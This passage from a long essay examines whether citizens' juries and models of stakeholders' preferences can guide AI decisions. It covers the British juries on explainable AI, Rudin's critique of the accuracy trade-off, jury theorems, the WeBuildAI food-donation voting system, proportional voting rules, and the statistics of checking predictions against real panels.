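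- **Criminal justice.** A system decides which people charged with minor offences may enter a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court.

In every scenario, the jurors chose between the same three systems, described by van der Veer and colleagues. System A follows rules written by human experts. It is right 75 per cent of the time and can fully explain its decisions. System B is a random forest, which combines many decision trees learned from data. It is right 85 per cent of the time, about as often as a human expert, and can show which factors mattered but not how. System C is a deep neural network that is right 95 per cent of the time but cannot explain its decisions.

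### What the jurors chose

The jurors discussed each scenario in small groups and then voted anonymously. The table combines the two juries' votes. Its last column shows how many jurors thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
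| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. A group in Coventry said of kidneys that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke.

Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. An explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time and show an offender what to change. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and thought biased decisions would be easier to challenge if people could see the reasons for them. Some thought instead that software might correct the biases of recruiters and police officers.

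The criminal justice vote had no obvious verdict, so a developer who wants to predict the verdict must first decide how to count the votes. System A came first with 15 votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors chose a more accurate system. If the eight who chose C would have preferred B to A, which seems likely, B would have beaten A by 21 votes to 15 in a head-to-head vote.

The published results do not include a vote on the three systems before the hearings, so they cannot show how many jurors changed their minds. The closest substitute is a screening question, in which 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with letting machines make more decisions without human involvement and ten were comfortable. After the hearings, more than 30 chose the unexplained system in each medical scenario, but the screening question mentioned neither medicine nor explanations, so the two results are not comparable.

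### What the jurors had to assume

The jurors decided how much explanation to give up for accuracy, but the organisers fixed the trade-off between them. Van der Veer and colleagues write that they assumed this trade-off and chose the accuracy levels to give jurors clear and consistent choices, which were not necessarily realistic. A full explanation reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points, whether the system was reading a brain scan or predicting how well somebody would do a job.

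The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report on the juries, acknowledges that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explainability a false dichotomy, that the organisers arguably overemphasised accuracy, and that they left out how robust the systems were. The wording may also have led jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. When the ICO discussed the results with industry, some participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if asked to imagine being the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

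The witnesses also differed between the medical and non-medical scenarios. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported stroke patients. For the other two, on recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation because it might explain some of the difference between the medical and non-medical votes.

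Other research shows that answers depend heavily on how the question is put. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but nobody had told them that it would be less accurate. By contrast, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a result much like the juries' medical votes. Like the jurors, its participants had read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, so their agreement with the jurors is not evidence that this is true.

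### Does explanation cost accuracy?

Three months before the juries met, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged the premise that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, calling it a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In her sense, an interpretable model is one with a form simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules. She argues that such models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure.

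Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. The simpler model may also be safer in practice, because staff enter the data for COMPAS by hand. If they get one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

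In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that the performance of different methods on the same data varied by at most 1 per cent. Because the engineers could understand the simple models, they spotted errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the method would have.

Rudin later gave a theoretical reason for this. Some outcomes are noisy, so two people with identical records can turn out differently. No model can predict such outcomes perfectly, and many models do about equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she co-wrote, lists bail, health care and lending among the areas where this happens. She accepts that very complex networks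 dominate in recognising objects in images and processing language, which are different because the input usually determines the right answer.

The evidence from others is more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate than interpretable ones, and a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and notes that systematic evaluations are still scarce. Its "interpretability tax" is computing time, because methods that look for very compact models take much longer to train. Together, the evidence supports a small or absent trade-off for many problems with structured data, but not a general rule that models can be made explainable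 without losing accuracy or training speed.

In the stroke scenario, the system reads brain scans, so a substantial gain in accuracy from deep learning is plausible. The kidney and criminal justice systems predict noisy outcomes from records, and Rudin expects simple models to do well at that. She would also doubt that any system could predict such outcomes correctly 95 per cent of the time. The largest vote for giving up explanations was in the kidney scenario, where patients might have gained nothing in return.

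The three options also left out the kind of model that Rudin recommends, a simple one learned from the same data as the neural network. System A used rules that experts had written by hand, without any machine learning, so the jurors compared an old technique with a new one.

Another possible way to avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability is to keep the accurate system and have a second program explain it afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the original system. The quality of these explanations is also difficult to measure. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations to test whether existing quality measures would score them lower. Measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged versions higher.

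### A correct prediction of a poor guide

A hospital might ask a model what a citizens' jury would say about an opaque system for allocating kidneys. A model trained on the 2019 votes would predict overwhelming support, and a new jury with the same briefing would probably agree. But if a simple, explainable system did just as well on the hospital's own data, the hospital would lose explanations without gaining accuracy. Thirteen jurors thought explanations were at least fairly important for kidney patients, and most of them still voted for system C because they believed it would make fewer mistakes.

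Van der Veer and colleagues conclude from the votes that lawmakers should not give people a right to an explanation in all circumstances. This follows if explanations make decisions worse. Where they don't, a general right harms patients much less, and the votes do not show that the jurors would have opposed it. The researchers accept that relatively simple models are sometimes just as accurate in health care.

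If a developer corrected the briefing and asked the model to predict the verdict again, the 2019 votes, like the Korean one, would not show how the answer would change, because every juror faced the same gaps in accuracy. An organiser could instead ask each juror how many extra mistakes in a thousand they would accept in return for a full explanation. Engineers could then measure the actual number of extra mistakes, and the jurors' answers would remain useful if that number changed.

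### When two equivalent juries disagree

The juries were similar enough to serve as a small test of whether a mini-public's verdict is repeatable. Van der Veer and colleagues found comparable votes in three of the four scenarios. The exception was recruitment, where Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B. The totals imply that one Coventry juror chose A and three chose C.

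Using the Coventry result to predict Manchester's would have overestimated support for system B by 44 percentage points. Two juries are too few to tell whether this difference was due to chance. Randomly splitting the 36 votes on recruitment into two groups of 18 would produce a difference at least this large about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance of seeing such a difference in at least one of the four scenarios is at most about 7 per cent. But jurors in the same room talk to each other, so one persuasive speaker or an early consensus in a small group could have moved many votes in Coventry.

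Such disagreement limits what any predictor can achieve. Suppose that, on some question, 80 per cent of equivalent panels would vote yes. Two of them would agree 68 per cent of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

One panel's verdict would therefore match another's only 68 per cent of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the odds and always predicted yes would be right only 80 per cent of the time. Developers should compare a predictor's accuracy with the rate of agreement between real panels, not with a perfect score.

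Vote shares have a similar limit, which depends on panel size. If the informed public would split evenly, sampling alone will typically put a random jury of 18 about 12 points away from 50 per cent, and a panel of 500 about 2 points away. A ten-point error was therefore a clear failure against the Korean panel but would be unremarkable against a single British jury.

Few panels besides the French regional assemblies of 2019 allow even a rough comparison. The RSA, a British charity that promotes public debate, ran juries on AI in health care, recruitment and criminal justice. Its participants also worried about unexplained hiring decisions. In health care, they were most concerned that AI would lack empathy, whereas the Coventry and Manchester jurors largely expected doctors to keep talking to patients. Because the RSA's juries had a different programme and question, this difference is not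 a failed replication, but it does suggest that changing the briefing changes what citizens pay attention to.

### How a juror can choose between experts

The organisers could have addressed the disputed premise by inviting Rudin to debate a defender of the trade-off in front of the jury. Jurors with no training in machine learning would then have had to decide who was right.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who could judge the experts' evidence directly would not need the experts, so Goldman suggests five other things to consider: how each expert handles the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, whether either has an interest in the outcome, and how often each has been right before.

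Each kind of evidence can mislead. A fluent reply may show only that someone is a good debater. A hundred experts who follow one teacher add little to what the teacher said. Competing experts can both have excellent credentials. Track records are the most promising evidence, since even a novice can check whether an eclipse occurred when an astronomer predicted it. But many expert claims can't be tested this way within a week, or ever.

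Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that ordinary people can use public information to judge whether someone has relevant training and publishes in the field, has conflicts of interest or a history of misleading claims, and answers criticism instead of repeating refuted points. People should then look for a consensus among those who pass. Her main example is climate change, where she thinks anyone with a basic education and web access can find the consensus and see that it deserves trust.

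Following the apparent expert consensus works well where researchers have studied a question for decades and largely agree, but less well on a newer question such as the accuracy of explainable AI. Rudin wrote in 2018 that, to her knowledge, every recent review implied that a trade-off between accuracy and explainability generally occurs. A careful juror who followed that apparent consensus would have sided against her, and would probably have been wrong about many decisions that use structured data.

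Checking for interests would have given the juror some reason to hesitate, because companies can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. In the ICO's discussions with industry, some participants similarly thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining AI decisions, when the real obstacles were cost and staff time. But a juror could not learn from this how accurate a particular kidney model is. For that, the jury needs a test on relevant data, or a way to break the technical dispute into points that lay people can check. Research on debate between experts before lay judges aims to provide such a way.

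### Why more jurors do not cure a bad briefing

In a large panel, the mistakes of individual members can cancel out, and the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 under what conditions this happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, results of this type are the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to find the truth. They apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether an explainable model makes more mistakes than an opaque one, and not to how much an explanation is worth.

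Suppose that each of three voters has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

With 101 voters, a correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance of this is

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

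where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. For p = 0.55, P is about 0.84. For p = 0.45, it is about 0.16, because a large group makes a slight tendency towards error as decisive as a slight tendency towards truth. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so a jury is most likely to fall below half when its members have learned something false.

The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent, and a shared briefing undermines this. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in court and on many expert panels, everyone votes on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

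Suppose 70 per cent of briefings are sound and 30 per cent are misleading. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right after a sound briefing and a 20 per cent chance after a misleading one. On average, a member is still right 55 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55). The table gives the percentage of correct majorities.

| Number of voters | Independent, 55% right | Independent, 45% right | Shared briefing, 55% right on average |
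|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 57 | 43 | 58 |
| 101 | 84 | 16 | 70 |
| 1,001 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 70 |

In this example, the shared briefing is sound 70 per cent of the time, so the majority's reliability levels off at 70 per cent, and adding 900 members does not raise it. A better briefing would help, but a vote cannot show that one is needed, because a large majority may reflect either good evidence or a shared mistake.

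Discussion can have a similar effect. Suppose each member would be right 55 per cent of the time alone, but has some chance of copying one respected speaker. When the speaker is wrong, a member can be right only by judging correctly without copying. Once the chance of copying exceeds about 9 per cent, this happens less than half the time (0.91 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50), and a large panel will usually be wrong too.

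Jury members become competent through briefing and discussion, so organisers cannot keep them independent by separating them and telling them nothing. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. A practical compromise is for separate teams, with different views of the disputed facts, to brief separate panels. The Coventry and Manchester juries agreed on the kidney case after hearing the same claims about the same three systems. Agreement between panels briefed by different teams would be better evidence that a verdict does not depend on one team's mistake.

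## Food donations: models of stakeholders vote on every delivery

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, a single employee may have to find recipients for more than 100 donations of expiring food in a day. Each choice is minor, but together they determine which neighbourhoods get food and how far volunteers drive. The Korean panel took a month to consider two reactors, and the English juries spent two days on four scenarios, so no panel could meet to decide every donation. Researchers instead built models of 23 stakeholders in the charity's work and had the models vote on who should receive each one.

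Researchers call this approach virtual democracy. A developer trains a model of each person's preferences, uses it to predict that person's vote on a new case, and combines the predicted votes by a fixed rule.

### Learning votes from driving dilemmas

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to driverless cars. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see an unavoidable accident and choose which of two groups the car should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18.25 million such choices, or 14 each on average.

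The system describes each outcome by a list of numbers x, such as how many victims there are and how old they are. It gives each person a list of weights θ, one for each number, and scores an outcome by multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up. Because people do not always answer consistently, the model adds random noise to the scores. The chance that someone prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

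P(x preferred to y) = Φ(θ · (x − y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If x scores one point higher, it is 84 per cent. The learning step finds the weights that best fit each person's answers.

Noothigattu and colleagues then average everyone's weights into a single model of society. When the car faces a dilemma, the system works out the rankings that this model implies and applies a voting rule to them. They prove that, in models of this kind, the outcome with the highest score in the averaged model wins under all the common voting rules. People therefore don't need to argue about which of these rules to use, but the fairness of the result depends on whether averaging was a fair way to combine their weights. The system is meant only for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law gives no answer.

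The researchers could test the accuracy of their learning and averaging steps on artificial data, where they had set the right answer themselves. But they had no real collective verdict to compare with the system's choices, because no one knows what 1.3 million people would have decided together about any of these accidents.

### Twenty-three models in Pittsburgh

One fifth of the organisations the food charity served were receiving 70 per cent of the donations, often because dispatchers had chosen convenient recipients. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so poorer areas receive less.

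*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity's stakeholders. The participants were three employees, six volunteers (counting as one a married couple who shared a model), and people from eight recipient organisations and six donors. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

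The models used eight facts about a possible delivery:

- the travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- its clients' access to fresh food
- the median income in their neighbourhood
- the poverty rate there
- the weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it had received in three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

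The researchers chose these from factors that stakeholders had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have biased the answers.

In the first session, each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing which of each pair should get the donation. The researchers fitted weights to these choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.

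The fifteen people who stayed to the end each chose between a model learned from their answers and a model made of rules they had written, without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the written rules. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched their owners' choices 83 per cent of the time on average and the written rules 78 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 per cent.

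Not everyone preferred the model that matched more of their answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices. A member of the charity's staff found that her written rule favoured poor areas while her choices favoured short journeys. She went with her choices because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. For people like these, what a model should predict depends on whether they are asked to write a rule or to decide individual cases.

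### Counting the votes

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings by a Borda count. In each ranking of m recipients, the last gets no points, the second-to-last gets one, and so on up to m − 1 for the first. The recipient with the most points across all the rankings wins.

All but one of the participants thought that a person's influence on the vote should depend on their role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 of every 100 votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each group splits its votes equally among its members, so one employee has about 15 votes and one donor fewer than two.

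Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a school programme or a pantry in a poor district, and that all the models within a group agree. The rankings below are invented.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Nearby pantry | School | Poor district |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby, school, poor | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | Poor, school, nearby | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | School, poor, nearby | 0 | 38 | 19 |
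| Donors | 11 | Poor, school, nearby | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

The school wins, although only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, the nearby pantry would win with 46 votes. If each of the 23 models had one vote, the poor district would win the Borda count, with 34 points to the school's 29. All three ways of counting the preferences are defensible. An assembly has to choose a voting rule too, but it usually does so for one decision, and its members can object when they see the result, whereas here the choice applies to every delivery.

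### What happened to the donations

Lee and colleagues ran the models on 1,760 real donations from five months of 2018 and compared the resulting allocations with the ones the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
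| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 100 when one recipient gets everything. Choosing recipients at random would have brought it down to 32, so an even spread is not hard to achieve. It is more impressive that the models sent food to poorer areas while shortening the journeys.

The researchers tested the models in a simulation, not on real deliveries. They applied some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the types of food each organisation handles, but not all of them, so the results probably overstate how well the models would perform. In the planned system, a dispatcher would see the top twelve recipients and make the final choice. Participants liked that arrangement. One employee pointed out that a computer will never know which recipient loves peaches and makes pies with them.

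### Individual votes are not an assembly's verdict

The result also doesn't show whether the models chose what the stakeholders would have chosen together. Lee and colleagues checked each person's model against that person's answers, but they did not bring the participants together to decide on a batch of donations, so there was no group decision to compare with the models' combined vote. With 23 people in one city, such a test would have required few resources.

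An assembly might well have reached a different result, because virtual democracy predicts individual votes and leaves out the discussion. There, a volunteer might tell the staff that she doesn't mind a longer drive, and the staff might then change their votes. Something like this did happen, but only after the models were finished, when participants saw the average models of the other groups. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, found that many did not, and began to question her own view.

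People also changed their minds without discussion. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. The researchers count this private reflection as a kind of deliberation. It can make a person's views more consistent, but it cannot bring in facts or objections that only somebody else knows.

A developer could get closer to an assembly by drawing a mini-public by lot, letting it study and discuss a set of cases, and only then collecting the comparisons. The models would apply the members' considered views to new cases. They would still not account for any argument first raised by a new case, and they would work only where a short list of numbers describes a case adequately, which is plausible for a carload of bread but much less so for a request to a chatbot. Lee and colleagues suggest that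 public deliberation may need to supplement voting where opinion is polarised.

### Averages that favour the majority

One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less after seeing from the models that its staff had given little weight to income, poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. Someone in her position might hope for at least some decisions to go her way, but averaging people's weights, as in the driving system, gives a minority less than its share.

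Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show this with a simplified population of two groups, each unanimous. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and an angle φ between the two groups' lists of weights measures how far apart they are. At 0 degrees the groups agree about everything, and at 180 degrees about nothing. If new cases are equally likely to fall in any direction, the averaged model sides with the minority in this share of the disputes:

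minority's share = arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)] / φ

A minority of 30 per cent would then do as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

When the groups want nearly opposite things, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's and barely change the direction of the average. Only the direction affects which outcome wins, so the majority gets its way almost every time, and the minority fares worst when the two groups disagree most.

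These figures apply when everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues find that if both groups exaggerate to pull the average their way, there is not always a stable outcome, and whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could gain from exaggerating in practice, because one person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems right for one food donor, but less so for an organised group with a clear interest in a whole class of decisions.

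This result does not apply directly to the food system, which does not average weights to make its decisions. But any rule that picks the most popular option separately for each decision can have a similar effect. If the same 51 per cent of voters agree every time, the other 49 per cent may never win.

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) propose sharing out influence over a series of decisions. In their simplest guarantee, if 30 per cent of voters agree in every round, at least 30 per cent of the decisions should be ones that some of them approve. Stronger versions protect groups that agree only some of the time.

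One of their rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter an equal budget. Suppose ten voters face ten decisions. Each voter starts with one credit, each decision costs one credit, and the supporters of the winning option split the cost. Seven voters who always agree can win seven decisions before they run out of credits. The other three can then win the remaining three. Under majority voting, the seven would win all ten.

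This rule requires the total number of decisions in advance, which an AI company rarely knows. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, works one case at a time and doesn't require that number, but its guarantees are somewhat weaker.

Chandak and colleagues tried the rules on the Moral Machine data. A dozen or so answers are too few to model one person accurately, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen to provoke disagreement. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84 per cent of the dilemmas, the combined model chose the most widely approved option, as simple approval voting would. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. The researchers describe this as a small experiment and warn against using such models to automate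 moral decisions without much more testing.

Proportional rules suit the food charity, where taking turns is a normal way to be fair. They suit other decisions badly, such as whether a chatbot should grant a dangerous request. Refusing it on Monday and granting it on Tuesday because a minority was owed a win would satisfy nobody. If every decision counts equally, a minority could also get its fair share of wins in cases it hardly cares about. No proportional rule of this kind can stop voters from gaining by misreporting what they want.

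### How many panels a check would take

Whatever the voting rule, someone has to check whether the system's decisions match those of real people. With millions of decisions, they have to check a sample. For example, a company that uses predicted verdicts to judge 10 million chatbot replies could draw some of the replies at random and put each to a validation panel.

As the earlier example of 100 panels showed, a clean record still leaves room for errors. In general, the upper bound p after n clean checks is the error rate at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

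(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 panels without a disagreement put the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate at 1 per cent, or up to 100,000 wrong decisions in 10 million. To lower that bound to 1,000 wrong decisions, the company would need 30,000 panels without a disagreement.

Even the best possible predictor is unlikely to match a panel's vote on every check, because equivalent panels sometimes disagree. If 98 per cent of panels would vote the same way on each question, the predictor would get through 300 checks without a miss only about once in 430 attempts (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0023).

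It is more realistic to estimate how often predictions and panels agree. If the true rate is around 80 per cent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 panels

At 300,000 dollars each, the panels would cost about 74 million dollars. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many. The number of panels hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes, so the check costs less per decision as volume grows. But the number of undetected mistakes grows in proportion to the volume.

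All of this assumes that the company draws the cases at random and that the stream of cases stays the same. If the company updates its model, or users start asking about something new, the old sample no longer represents the current cases.

### Sending the right cases to people

A plain random sample is inefficient when a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million replies concern something serious, such as medical advice or a threat of violence. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them. The company could instead check 150 serious replies and 150 others. If it found no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2 per cent in each group, or 2,000 mistakes among the serious replies and 198,000 among the rest. The bound for minor replies is looser than before, but the company learns more about the replies that could hurt people. To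 estimate the overall error rate from this sample, it must weight each group by its true size.

It can also send uncertain cases to people before acting. The food system already gives a rough signal of uncertainty, because its screen shows each recipient's Borda score as a share of the maximum. In the example above, the school won with 119 points, while a unanimous favourite would have scored the maximum of 200. A dispatcher might take that gap as a reason to look more closely.

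If the company refers the least certain 2 per cent of its 10 million replies, people must review 200,000 cases. At 100 cases per person per day, that is about a year's work for nine people. This is affordable, but nine employees are not a mini-public, and their rulings may differ from what citizens would decide. Some of the referred cases should therefore go to validation panels as well.

Referral works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the Korean simulation, all six language models agreed on the wrong verdict, so a company that took their agreement as a sign of confidence would not have referred the case to people. The company therefore also has to check its system's stated confidence against real panels, which should agree with about 95 per cent of the predictions given a 95 per cent chance. Some random checks must always come from the cases the system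 rates as easy, because mistakes made with high confidence are never referred.

A model's prediction may be uncertain because the question is unlike anything in its training data, in which case a panel's verdict adds useful data. It may also be uncertain because citizens are divided. Another panel will not resolve their disagreement, and the company may do better to offer users a choice or explain the disagreement.

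### Combining a few real verdicts with many predictions

A regulator might want to know something simpler than which decisions are wrong, such as what share of a chatbot's replies citizens would object to. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number of predictions with a small number of real answers:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (real verdict − prediction) over the checked cases

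Suppose the model predicts that panels would object to 30 per cent of the 10 million replies. The regulator has panels check 300 at random. They object to 24 that the model had passed, and pass 36 that it had flagged. The correction is (24 − 36)/300, or minus 4 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 26 per cent.

How much this helps depends on how often the model agrees with the panels. Here it agreed in 240 of 300 cases, or 80 per cent, and the margin of error is about 5 points. The regulator would have got the same margin by ignoring the model and counting the panels' objections. With only 15 disagreements in 300, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points. Reaching that margin without the model would take about four times as many panels. A model therefore has to be very accurate before it saves much money on checking. A later version of the method adjusts how much the estimate relies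 on the model, so that a poor model does little harm.

The method also rests on several assumptions:

- The checked cases must be a random sample of the stream, or one whose sampling odds the regulator knows and corrects for.
- The developer must not have trained the model on the verdicts used to check it.
- The panels' verdicts must be worth having, since the calculation treats them as the truth.

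Even when all of this holds, the method corrects only the average, and a particular user cannot learn from it whether the system judged their case correctly.

### A board that rules on a few cases

Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. The board, which began taking cases in 2020, consists of lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so it is a panel of experts rather than a mini-public. In 2023, it received just under 400,000 appeals and published a little over 50 decisions, roughly one for every 7,500 appeals.

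The board picks cases that are difficult or that affect many people. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, which has also committed to treating identical posts in similar circumstances the same way where feasible. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can decline. A single case can therefore influence how the company handles many others, much as a court's precedent does. Another way to handle high volume is to write general rules in advance.

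Choosing cases from users' appeals is a sensible way to get guidance on hard questions, but a poor way to measure how often Meta is wrong. Users appeal only when they are unhappy, and the board then selects from those appeals, so the board's decisions to overturn Meta in about nine out of ten cases in 2023 do not show its error rate across all posts. Some of the board's shorter decisions deal with posts where Meta had already admitted its mistake once the board asked about them. A predictor trained on such rulings would learn mainly from disputed cases, and its developer would still need to test it on a random sample of ordinary ones.

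## Emergencies: a rapid pandemic panel and the AI incident of July 2026

In May 2020, the British government began testing a phone app on the Isle of Wight that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The government needed to decide quickly whether to offer it to the whole country, but a citizens' jury usually takes about four months to prepare and run. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI, joined three other organisations to find out whether the public could deliberate faster.

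### Three weeks on Zoom

*Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (Traverse, Ada Lovelace Institute and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers advertised through mutual aid groups and community organisations in Kent and the London borough of Camden. They invited 31 of the 54 people who expressed interest, and 28 stayed to the end for £120 each. The group roughly matched the population but had slightly too many women and too few of the youngest and oldest, and everyone in it was already online. Because the organisers picked from volunteers instead of drawing lots, it was not quite a mini-public, although the Institute calls it one.

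The participants met seven times on Zoom over three weeks. Each week, one or two specialists spoke for ten minutes and then answered questions for the rest of a 90-minute session. Small groups held separate hour-long discussions. Including some individual tasks, each person spent about ten hours on the panel. The project took ten weeks from idea to findings, most of it spent on work outside the three weeks of sessions.

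Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) reports four conditions for a trustworthy app:

- The government should publish clear evidence on whether it works.
- Independent reviewers should assess it.
- Users should know who holds which data, for what purpose and for how long.
- The designers should protect vulnerable groups, for example by making sure that proof of immunity does not become a gateway to privileges.

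The Institute published its first account on 12 June. On 18 June, the BBC reported that the government was switching to a design based on technology from Apple and Google. A vote on the original app would have been out of date within a week, but the four conditions were general enough to apply equally well to its replacement. They were also too general for a minister to use in deciding whether a particular app was ready to launch.

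### What speed cost

The organisers had planned to interview half the participants by telephone but ran out of time and money. They left out an online chat forum because the schedule was too short. They also found that an hour was not enough for a group discussion, since some participants were only starting to engage when the session ended. They recommend 90 minutes next time.

The main problem was a lack of evidence, which more time for discussion would not have solved. The government had not published the results of the Isle of Wight trial, so nobody could tell the participants how well the app worked. Among the 24 who answered surveys at both the start and end of the project, the number who felt poorly informed about the app rose from nine to thirteen. The organisers attribute this to people learning which of their questions had no answer. By contrast, the Korean panel's test scores rose,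 but that test covered settled facts.

The organisers did not ask for recommendations, partly because no public body had commissioned the work and partly because too little evidence was public for participants to weigh trade-offs. The project therefore produced no vote that a model could have been trained to predict.

News also changed opinions while the panel was meeting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020) reports that participants began with a strong sense of solidarity, but their trust in public institutions fell substantially after the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled to Durham during lockdown. The Institute also warns that the method would need to change for polarising subjects such as abortion, where building trust within a group takes weeks or months.

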